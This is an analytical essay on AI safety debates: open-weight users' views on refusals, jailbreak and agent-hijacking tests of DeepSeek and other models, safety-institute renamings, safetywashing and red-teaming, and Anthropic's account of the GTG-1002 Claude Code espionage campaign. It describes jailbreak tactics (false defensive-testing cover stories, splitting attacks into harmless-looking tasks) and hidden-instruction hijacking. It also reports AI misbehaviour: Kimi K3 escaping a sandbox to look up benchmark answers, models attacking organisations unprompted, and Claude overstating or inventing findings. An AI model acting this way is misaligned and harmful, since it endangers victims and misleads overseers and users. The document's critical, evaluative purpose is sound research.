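*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, examines posts and comments on r/LocalLLaMA from March 2023 to 30 January 2025. The researchers had 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments after removing bots, deleted items and one-word replies. They used software to sort the posts into topics, then picked the relevant topics and took the most-commented posts from each. One researcher labelled these discussions by theme.

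The paper describes this smaller sample as 134 posts with 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts with 14,813 comments in another. The larger comment count matches the reported average of 119 comments per post, so it probably includes all comments on the sampled posts, while 2,270 is probably the number of labeled comments. The paper doesn't explain the ten-post difference.

Members ran models at home because they wanted control. One complained that ChatGPT's updates had repeatedly broken his workflows, and others did not want to send private data to a company. Some also wanted to avoid what the researchers call "prescriptive censorship". These members found the safety filters of commercial models "paternalistic", and one compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". They also doubted that restricting open models would help, because they thought criminals would always find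 tools. Some suspected that companies talk about safety to get regulations that would shut out competitors.

But censorship was a minor theme, with 34 of the 1,257 labels on openness and adoption (just under 3%), compared with 314 for open source, 284 for tinkering and 129 for privacy. None of the 14 themes deals with models pursuing their own aims. This fits the idea that members rarely think of safety training as anything but an obstacle. The support is weak, though, because the researchers were studying openness and their sample may have missed threads about alignment.

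The study can't show what developers in general think. Choosing the most-commented posts favours arguments over routine help. The median user in the sample wrote only one comment, which could be a settled view or a passing remark. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the public, and 99% of the forum's users had no profile label that might have indicated their occupation. The data also end one day before Cisco published its test of DeepSeek, which produced the most publicised safety score any open-weight model had received.

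### Uncensored models and the charge of censorship

An "uncensored" model is an open-weight model that someone has altered to stop it refusing requests, usually by training it a little further, and uploaded for others to use. Members of r/LocalLLaMA used such models for horror stories and erotic role-play, among other things, and valued being able to set their own safety standards. Some thought that blocking sexual content made a model reason worse, an opinion that Lee and colleagues recorded but did not test.

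Many people who want uncensored models also object in principle, because they see alignment as censorship in which a company decides what adults may read and calls the result safety. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, give this view considerable support, although they reject its most radical conclusion. Like Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, they argue that alignment techniques can serve bad ends, but they focus on censorship and argue that every improvement in the techniques also gives censors a better tool.

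Ball and Hackemann find examples at each stage of building a model. Chinese companies filter politically sensitive material out of training data. China's internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. After training, a separate filter can still remove an answer, and Financial Times journalists saw a Chinese model's criticism of Xi Jinping replaced with a refusal. Ball and Hackemann also cite Elon Musk's company, which changed the hidden instructions of its model Grok to reflect his political views.

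Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, but they also set out a libertarian case for stopping it altogether. The argument is that nobody expects Microsoft to check every Word document for dangerous instructions, so it is unclear why an AI company should decide what an adult may ask for. On this view, jailbreaks are "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get around internet censorship. Ball and Hackemann oppose stopping the research because criminals would find unprotected models useful and the stakes rise as AI systems act with less supervision. They would rather have competing models, outside audits and public tests for suppressed information.

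The examples show that censors can use these techniques, but not that every use is censorship. Ball and Hackemann themselves count a use as misuse only if it violates human rights such as free expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest the decision. A refusal to explain how to build a bomb doesn't obviously meet either condition, while a hidden instruction to promote the owner's politics does. The charge of censorship is also weaker against open-weight models than against the closed services that hundreds of millions of people use, because someone who can remove a model's refusals at home is barely restricted by them.

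The charge also covers only part of alignment, since nearly all these examples concern what a model will tell people. Alignment includes training a model to admit that its code failed a test, which doesn't restrict what anyone can read. But developers use much the same methods to teach honesty and refusals, so it would be useful to know whether removing the refusals also makes a model less honest about its own work.

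### How people take a refusal

Some of the resentment may come from the way models refuse. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 480 people eight chatbot exchanges each. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a site for paid research volunteers, so the sample was drawn from the public and not specifically from developers. Each request was neutral on its face, such as one for classic jokes, but came with a motive for the participant to imagine, such as compiling a humor book or finding jokes to use against a particular group.

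The chatbot answered in full, refused flatly, refused with a reason, suggested a safer topic, or partially complied. Partial compliance meant giving general information without usable detail and without mentioning that anything was missing. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with bad intentions. The motive made almost no difference, which may be partly because it was pretend, but the results suggest that user satisfaction is a poor guide to where a safeguard should be.

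Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, which models rarely use on their own. It has a drawback that their measures of user experience may not capture. They describe it as creating "an illusion of compliance", so a developer who adopted it would be training the model to hide that it was holding back. A flat refusal is irritating, but the user knows about it, whereas a programmer who received deliberately vague security advice might act on it. Making safeguards more popular this way would make the model less honest, and honesty is one of the main aims of alignment.

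### Two tests of DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. On 31 January, Cisco published a safety test of R1 that it had carried out with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania for less than $50. The team drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and used a program to search for jailbreaks. The program found a working jailbreak for each of the 50 requests, an attack success rate of 100%.

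Fortune (2025) reported that R1 had "failed every single test". Some comparison models also did poorly. SecurityWeek reported attack success rates of 26% for o1 and between 36% and 96% for the others. The 36% was for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

With 50 requests, a rate of 96% means 48 successes. A model that would comply with 96% of all such requests has about a 13% chance (0.96^50) of complying with all 50 in a sample. Cisco's test therefore clearly separates R1 from o1 and Claude, but can't reliably separate R1 from the weakest of the other models. One reader pointed out under Cisco's post that Llama and GPT-4o had not fared much better.

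The think tank CSIS wrote in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* that GPT-4o had blocked 86% of the harmful prompts in Cisco's test. GPT-4o can't have blocked that many, because every model except o1 had an attack success rate of at least 36% and so blocked at most 64%. Another reader of Cisco's post gave 86% as ChatGPT's failure rate, so CSIS probably mistook the failure rate for the block rate. Anyone relying on CSIS would have thought the best-known American chatbot was fairly safe, when the attack had worked on it most of the time.

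Cisco also suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". A reader replied that DeepSeek had more likely put little effort into safety. The test results are consistent with both explanations, and separating them would require comparing two models that had the same safety training but only one of which was built cheaply. Cisco had a commercial interest too, because it recommended that businesses buy safeguards from third parties and used a similar testing method in its own AI security product.

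On 30 September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, published a broader evaluation. It compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

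CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. That gave DeepSeek's users a reason to be suspicious, but a gap of 94% to 8% is too wide to put down to presentation. In a later evaluation of another Chinese model, CAISI described R1-0528 as the most censored Chinese model it had tested, referring to its answers on politically sensitive topics. Since R1-0528 was strict about Chinese politics despite being lax about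 crime, DeepSeek probably knew how to train refusals, and the model probably refused what its developer, or its developer's government, cared about most.

### What a score measures

Some commenters on Cisco's post thanked the researchers, while others rejected the idea behind the test. One called it a "self-censorship benchmark" and argued that an open model has no jail to break. Another thought R1 was more secure than o1 because people can run it on their own hardware. The commenters were just people who happened to read a corporate blog, but the critics among them made much the same case as the members of r/LocalLLaMA.

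Part of the disagreement is over the word "security". Cisco measured how well a model protects other people from its user, while the reader who preferred R1 was thinking of how well the user's own data are protected from a company. A model can do well at one and badly at the other, so Cisco's 100% result doesn't refute the reader, and running R1 at home doesn't protect the victims of a criminal who also runs it at home. But hijacking harms the person running the model. People who dislike refusals because they think a model should obey its owner have good reason to avoid one that readily obeys strangers, and CAISI's hijacking result deserved more of their attention than either jailbreak score.

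Another reader objected that people were confusing the model with the service. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explained that CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights, so it wasn't testing any filters on the company's website. This is the right way to test what a criminal can download, but a poor guide to what a customer of DeepSeek's app would experience.

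Agarwal (2026), of the little-known auditor Anzen Research, tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 in two set-ups. In one, Moonshot hosted the model with its filter on and reasoning on. In the other, another company hosted the model with no filter and reasoning off. The results differed so much that Agarwal thought single scores were too unstable to base policy on. Because several settings changed at once, the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

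Even a good score may cover only a narrow kind of request. Z.ai, another Chinese company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, and didn't mention malice.

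That isn't necessarily a failure, because defenders build exploits too, and refusing to help them would be over-refusal. But it does mean the refusal score is a poor guide to what the model will do for an attacker who doesn't mention his plans. And because people can remove an open-weight model's refusals, CAISI treats prompt-only tests as a "lower bound" on how easily the model could be misused.

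None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded, though the model was easier to hijack than closed American models when an automated system searched for new attacks. A Chinese developer was evidently able to make an open-weight model much harder to hijack than R1.

These tests give developers an incentive to train models to refuse requests that sound malicious, which is easier than working out who is asking and why. Users of open-weight models do little to reward this training. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites had risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025, the month in which Cisco gave R1 the worst possible score. Ability and price probably account for most of that growth, but the score did not stop it. Governments and corporate buyers care more about refusals, so a developer who wants to satisfy everyone needs a safeguard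 that lowers the risk without annoying users.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Beijing-based Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company did not want the release to push the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the cyberattack material.

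The released model is still much better at hacking than the one it replaced, K3, which solved 33.3% of the tasks. The cut removed 9.5 points from what would have been a 57.2-point improvement, or about a sixth of it. It also dropped K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that scored 85.7% on the same test. If a criminal can already download a better model, releasing K3.1 Pro adds little to what he can do, at least on the tasks in this test.

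Removing hacking lessons from the training of K3's successor is a form of misuse prevention that changes what the model can do but not its aims. K3 attempted offensive hacking when CAISI and its British counterpart asked it to, despite its safeguards, and removing the lessons would not by itself make its successor less willing. Nor would it address K3's best-known misbehavior. Constantin reported that K3 escaped a test sandbox in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. Weaker hacking skills may usefully make such an escape harder, but a model that still cheated whenever it could would be misaligned.

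How long the protection lasts depends on how easily someone can restore the missing skill. Ball and Hackemann note that filtering the data used in the first, largest stage of training changes a model's knowledge more deeply than later adjustments do. Maier (2026) observes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot may therefore have removed the skill during later training, which would make it easier to restore.

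K3's history also suggests that such gaps can close quickly. The Decoder suggested that its hacking scores may have been weak because Moonshot trained it partly on answers from Claude, as the White House alleged, and Anthropic's classifiers block answers about advanced hacking. If so, Anthropic's safeguards accidentally filtered a competitor's training data. Further training then took the uncut successor from 33.3% to 90.5% within months. Most people lack Moonshot's resources, but they would need to recover only the last 9.5 points. An outside group could measure the protection by retraining the released weights on hacking material and recording the cost of getting back to 90%.

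Moonshot also had its reputation to consider. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reported the announcement in the context of growing fear about AI-powered hacking. Publishing both scores let the company advertise both its restraint and its skill. But it also disclosed that the released model was more than twice as good at hacking as K3, which it could have left out if it cared only about appearances. The same decision can bring good publicity and reduce risk, so Moonshot's motive matters less than whether it will keep the policy.

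That is doubtful, because the limit Moonshot described depends on what other open-weight models can do. If a competitor releases one that scores 95%, Moonshot could restore everything it removed without contradicting its reason for removing it.

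## The British and American safety institutes change their names

CAISI, the American institute, dropped the word "safety" from its name less than four months before it published its test of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. Its British counterpart had dropped the word that February. Both offices test advanced AI models for their governments. The dates and documents mostly suggest that the changes were political, although the British case is less clear than the American one. A less well supported explanation is that incidents had drawn attention to misuse, so governments began to talk about security instead of safety.

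### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* contrasted this with the institute's 2023 remit, which had included social harms.

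Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) gave two reasons for the new name in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee. The name matched what the public expected of such a body, and AI systems had become clearly better over the previous 18 months at the things that matter most to national security. He named no incident. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, so misalignment stayed in the institute's remit. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias.

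The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected to the military side of the change. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, warned in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could clear AI systems for defence use before they were ready. She wanted evaluation kept well away from industry partnerships. She had some cause for concern, because the government's press release on the change also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose models the British institute tests, on using AI in public services.

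### The United States, June 2025

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center would make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American and foreign systems and resist foreign regulation of American technology. Its list of duties mentions covert, malicious behavior only in AI systems built by adversaries.

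Much of the old institute survived. The center stayed within NIST and kept a taskforce that brings together several agencies to test models for national security risks. According to NIST, the taskforce was still expanding in May 2026. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Writing a month later, Carvao (2025) saw priorities shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition.

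Five days before the announcement, the administration was apparently still planning to keep "safety" in the institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) cited a source who had seen a draft press release giving the renamed office largely the same duties as before. If the draft was genuine, officials dropped the word in those last five days, a change that is hard to explain by anything they had learned about AI risk.

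By October 2026 the office had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and NIST now uses it as the title of its general page on AI. Congress may change the name again. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill to put the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) calls it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation".

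### Did incidents cause the change?

The best-known misuse cases came too late to have caused either renaming. Anthropic disclosed the Claude Code espionage campaign nine months after Kyle's speech and five months after Lutnick's statement. DeepSeek is a more plausible cause, since Cisco reported a 100% attack success rate against it two weeks before Kyle spoke in Munich, and Kyle's letter ordered the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He may have had DeepSeek in mind, but he was describing a new kind of product rather than an actual attack.

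Politics explains more of what each government dropped. Britain's institute stopped working on bias and free speech, subjects on which any finding would have been controversial. The change came days after an AI summit in Paris and weeks after the government published a plan for growth through AI. That plan did not contain the words "harm", "safety" or "threat", according to a TechCrunch count repeated in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) likewise attributed the American change to the administration's priority on innovation.

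CAISSI's name is a further test of whether incidents determine what governments call these offices. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked real organisations without anyone telling them to. If incidents determined the names, the next one should have referred to models getting out of control, but it used the president's favourite phrase instead.

A weaker version of the claim may still be true. Ministers can explain fraud and child abuse images to the public more easily than misalignment, so misuse may have made "security" an easy word to defend, even if it was not why they wanted a new one. The official statements cannot settle whether it did.

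The British institute's spending is the best evidence that alignment work can continue after a name change. It launched the Alignment Project with £15 million in July 2025, five months after the renaming and a week after the White House called for similar funding, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute asked whether AI systems would become harder to oversee, and it has also reported on models that cheated in its own tests.

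The project describes this research in security terms. *Our priority research areas* covers two questions: how to stop AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security" even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. The second is alignment in the strict sense. In February the government promised a second round of funding for that summer, but the project later said on its website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

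The American center has a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. ABC News reported that it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research and had been asked to report informally to the White House. However, NIST lists new guidance from CAISSI on handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps a user do something dangerous.

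The center's recent work with Scale AI is about misuse. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. The government chose the subject. Scale tested roughly 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as having both kinds of use. They were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

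### Misuse by people in charge

Researchers also use words this broadly. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, argues that "misuse" covers two threats with different remedies. In the first, AI gives weak actors a weapon that others cannot easily defend against. His example is a terrorist group that could not make a biological weapon without help. In the second, AI gives people who are already powerful far more power, so that a head of government could stage a coup or the chief executive of an AI company could become a dictator.

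A developer can reduce the first threat by training models to refuse or by removing dangerous knowledge from their training data. Neither measure does much to stop a chief executive who controls the training. Shlegeris suggests addressing that threat with transparency, so that a small conspiracy cannot stay hidden, and with security against insiders. He accuses people of defending their work with the modest claim that terrorists should not get weapons, while implying the much larger one that they are dealing with misuse in general. As a result, developers may overinvest in refusals and neglect the concentration of power.

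A reply to Shlegeris makes the division less sharp. An executive planning a coup would get no help from a model with robust refusals, so he would need a version without them, and a company can require several people to approve access to that version. Jailbreak resistance then also protects against insiders, provided the approval process works. According to the same reply, though, refusals would not prevent much of what powerful people do with power, such as increasing surveillance of dissidents. Most of the proposed remedies also do not help when a government takes control of a system legally.

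Kyle's announcement fits Shlegeris's complaint fairly well. Kyle promised protection from people who would use AI against British institutions, and he named the Home Office and the defence ministry's laboratory as partners. An office with those partners can study criminals, but it is badly placed to examine how its own government might misuse AI.

### The projection problem

A related argument is that misalignment researchers start from the danger of a superintelligent system and then "project" their agenda onto today's chatbots. Alignment evaluations become safety checks for a product, and methods for overseeing a superintelligence become ordinary monitoring. The researchers still believe they are working on the larger risk, but they are now working on whether a product is safe enough to ship. Companies would pay for that work anyway, so charitable money adds little. It may even bring more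 dangerous systems sooner, much as making self-driving cars safer would put more of them on the road.

Critics who make this argument also object to experiments in which a model deceives or blackmails someone in an invented scenario. They say these experiments show only that the model can reason through a story, and that calling the result misalignment mistakes an engineering failure for evidence that the system has aims of its own.

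The point about money is sound where a company already has a reason to fix the problem. The work would also help with the larger risk if methods developed on current models carried over to much stronger ones, but the argument assumes they mostly do not. The point about invented scenarios is weaker now, because models have since broken into real systems that were not part of any researcher's scenario. Those incidents don't prove that the models had lasting aims, but they make product safety and the larger risk harder to separate.

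### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how often safety tests really measure general ability rather than safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined these into one capabilities score per model, a weighted sum that gives most weight to the tests that best separate the models. (This score is the first principal component, and it captured about 71% of the variation.) They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

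| Safety test | A high score means the model | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | gives answers people are likely to prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists them | −31% |
| Sycophancy | does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks hazardous knowledge | −88% |

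Ren and colleagues found that scores on about half the safety tests they examined closely tracked models' capabilities. A company can raise its scores on those tests by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. The researchers call this safetywashing and blame it on public relations, grant applications and the habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

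MT-Bench, one of the paper's "alignment" tests, measures whether people would like an answer. It can't show what a model does when nobody is checking, so its high correlation with ability is a reason to doubt the label, not evidence that more capable models are automatically more aligned. Jailbreak resistance did not improve with scale, so researchers who want to show progress that is clearly about safety have a good reason to work on it. This is another way misuse prevention could come to dominate the field, even without political pressure.

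Critics commented on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by the paper's team. One pointed out that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so capability and safety could rise together without one causing the other. Someone could also lower a correlation by choosing different models. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations were not fixed properties of the tests and defended them as a starting point. He also accepted that a test on which all models score about the same is hard to exploit, however high its correlation.

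Later work supports the critics on the choice of models. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 across nine models, but at 0.16 across 20.

They also found a flaw in R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so it scores

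2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) ≈ 0.69.

Five of the 21 real models scored lower. The choice of test matters as much as the formula. Of 18 models that took three of the tests, Llama-3.1-8B came first at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless records. The first score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses from one that can't do the task.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81% covered only known risks, for example with fixed lists of jailbreaks. These scores are easy to publish and compare, but they would not reveal a model doing something its developers had not thought of.

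### Is red-teaming theater?

Red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, is supposed to find what fixed tests miss. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including those on Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, to judge whether the practice was a "silver bullet or security theater". All six found harmful behavior, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and only three made examples of that behavior public. Paid volunteers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to return to harmful behavior that was easy to provoke, so harder risks could go untested. There was no consensus on what counted as red-teaming or what a company should report afterwards.

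Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red-teaming as the answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". They objected to the use of the term to reassure regulators rather than to the testing itself, which in every case had found harms that more systematic methods seemed to miss. No release was stopped, but this is weaker evidence of theater than it seems, because security testers usually expect a company to repair a flaw, not abandon the product. However, companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to tell whether they had repaired anything.

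Practice has improved since then, mostly on misuse. By January 2025 Microsoft had red-teamed over 100 products, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes attacks on whole systems instead of models alone. The British institute now measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The institute still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The measurement is hard to dismiss as theater because it could have come out badly and a later team can repeat it.

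Other complaints have persisted. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that testers still focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and that red-teaming is only a small part of what safety needs. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, says that safety claims "still rely entirely" on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. "Entirely" is too strong, because the British institute tests leading models before and after release. But it also works with the companies whose models it tests to strengthen safeguards, and its American counterpart depends on voluntary agreements with them.

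## The Claude Code espionage campaign of 2025

Outsiders can test a released model but can't see how other customers use it, so much of what the public knows about the misuse of commercial models comes from the companies that sell them. On 13 November 2025, Anthropic described the most autonomous misuse its investigators had seen. Some readers took the account as proof that the company's safeguards were worthless, and others thought it was an advertisement.

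### What Anthropic reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

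The attackers chose the targets. Software they had written then divided the work among several copies of Claude Code, which looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Claude needed human approval at a few points, such as before a break-in and before data left the victim's network. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

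That figure is a share of the labour, not a success rate. In one example from the report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was between 1% and 14%. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people did the hardest step, building the software that ran the attack. People also reviewed Claude's results before it moved on to the next stage. Klein thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

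Anthropic (2025) had reported an earlier case in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and threatened to publish it unless they paid ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic called this "vibe hacking", after "vibe coding", the practice of letting a model write a program from loose instructions. A person directed that operation throughout, whereas GTG-1002's operators stepped in much less often, despite having more targets.

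The day after publishing its account of GTG-1002, Anthropic corrected the shorter post that accompanied it. It had written that Claude made "thousands of requests per second" and changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The full report also gives a rate of several operations per second, so the mistake was probably made in writing the post. Even the corrected figure doesn't support Anthropic's conclusion that human hackers could never match Claude's speed, because human hackers use scanning software, which ordinarily sends several requests a second too.

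The wrong figure kept circulating after the correction. A thread on the forum Tildes, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, preserves the original sentence. Rob Lee repeated the figure more than a month later in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* to argue that attacks now move too fast for human defenders. Lee is head of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. Other coverage overstated or understated the attack's success. CyberScoop reported in its opening paragraph that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, though Anthropic had claimed only a handful of breaches. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that Anthropic said it had prevented the attack.

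### What failed and what worked

The refusal training did not stop the attackers, who told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing for a legitimate firm and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The classifiers evidently did not stop them either, since Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards.

Account monitoring detected the attack, but only after it had gone on long enough to become noticeable. Anthropic then spent ten days investigating its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. According to Lee, detection came within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, which he considered fast for something so hard to spot. By then, several intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic also found signs that the attackers had given other teams their access to victims' systems, which banning accounts would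 not revoke.

Better refusals may not have helped much. The Hacker News commenter EMM_386 pointed out that a model asked to carry out one step of a penetration test can't tell an honest tester from a criminal, because every step has legitimate uses. A model strict enough to stop GTG-1002 would probably also have refused many honest testers. Monitoring is better suited to catching such an attack because it covers many requests.

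Because this was misuse, the campaign is weak evidence about what Claude would do with nobody directing it. But Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, which does bear on alignment. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic correctly described this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but the same behavior would harm an honest customer. In the blog post *The AI Security Shakedown*, the web developer Nielsen asked whether the company considered it a feature or a bug. The problem is reliability if Claude was mistaken, but if it reported successes that its own results contradicted, that is the kind of dishonesty that alignment training should remove. Anthropic did not publish enough detail to tell which it was.

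### Two complaints that undercut each other

Some readers concluded that Anthropic's safety claims were empty. Hacker News commenter ACCount37 wrote that getting such models to comply "isn't actually hard" and that bypassing the filters for a few things had taken about an hour. Another commenter there asked why the company was not liable for crimes committed with its product and accused it of congratulating itself. A commenter on cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) wrote that Anthropic should be "investigated and charged" and thanked it for its confession.

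A commenter called jnwatson suggested that security professionals reach this conclusion quickly because they assume an attacker will adapt and keep trying, so they treat any successful attack as significant. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, judge a model by its attack success rate and regard a lower rate as progress. By the security professionals' standard, the GTG-1002 campaign settles the question. The campaign shows that a patient attacker with a plausible cover story could get past Claude's refusals, but it doesn't show how many other attackers the safeguards stopped.

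Most of the prominent critics made the opposite complaint, that Anthropic had exaggerated the attack. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things" that existing tools can detect. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that he put the likely operational impact at zero. Another researcher, Daniel Card, called the report "marketing guff" and said AI was a "super boost" but could not think. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why the models give attackers what they want 90% of the time when "the rest of us" get flattery, stonewalling and nonsense.

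Tentler misread the 90% figure. Claude did up to 90% of the work, but that doesn't mean it gave the attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. It also gave them plenty of nonsense, which they had to check for. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*, Tentler wanted to see logs, which was the right thing to ask for.

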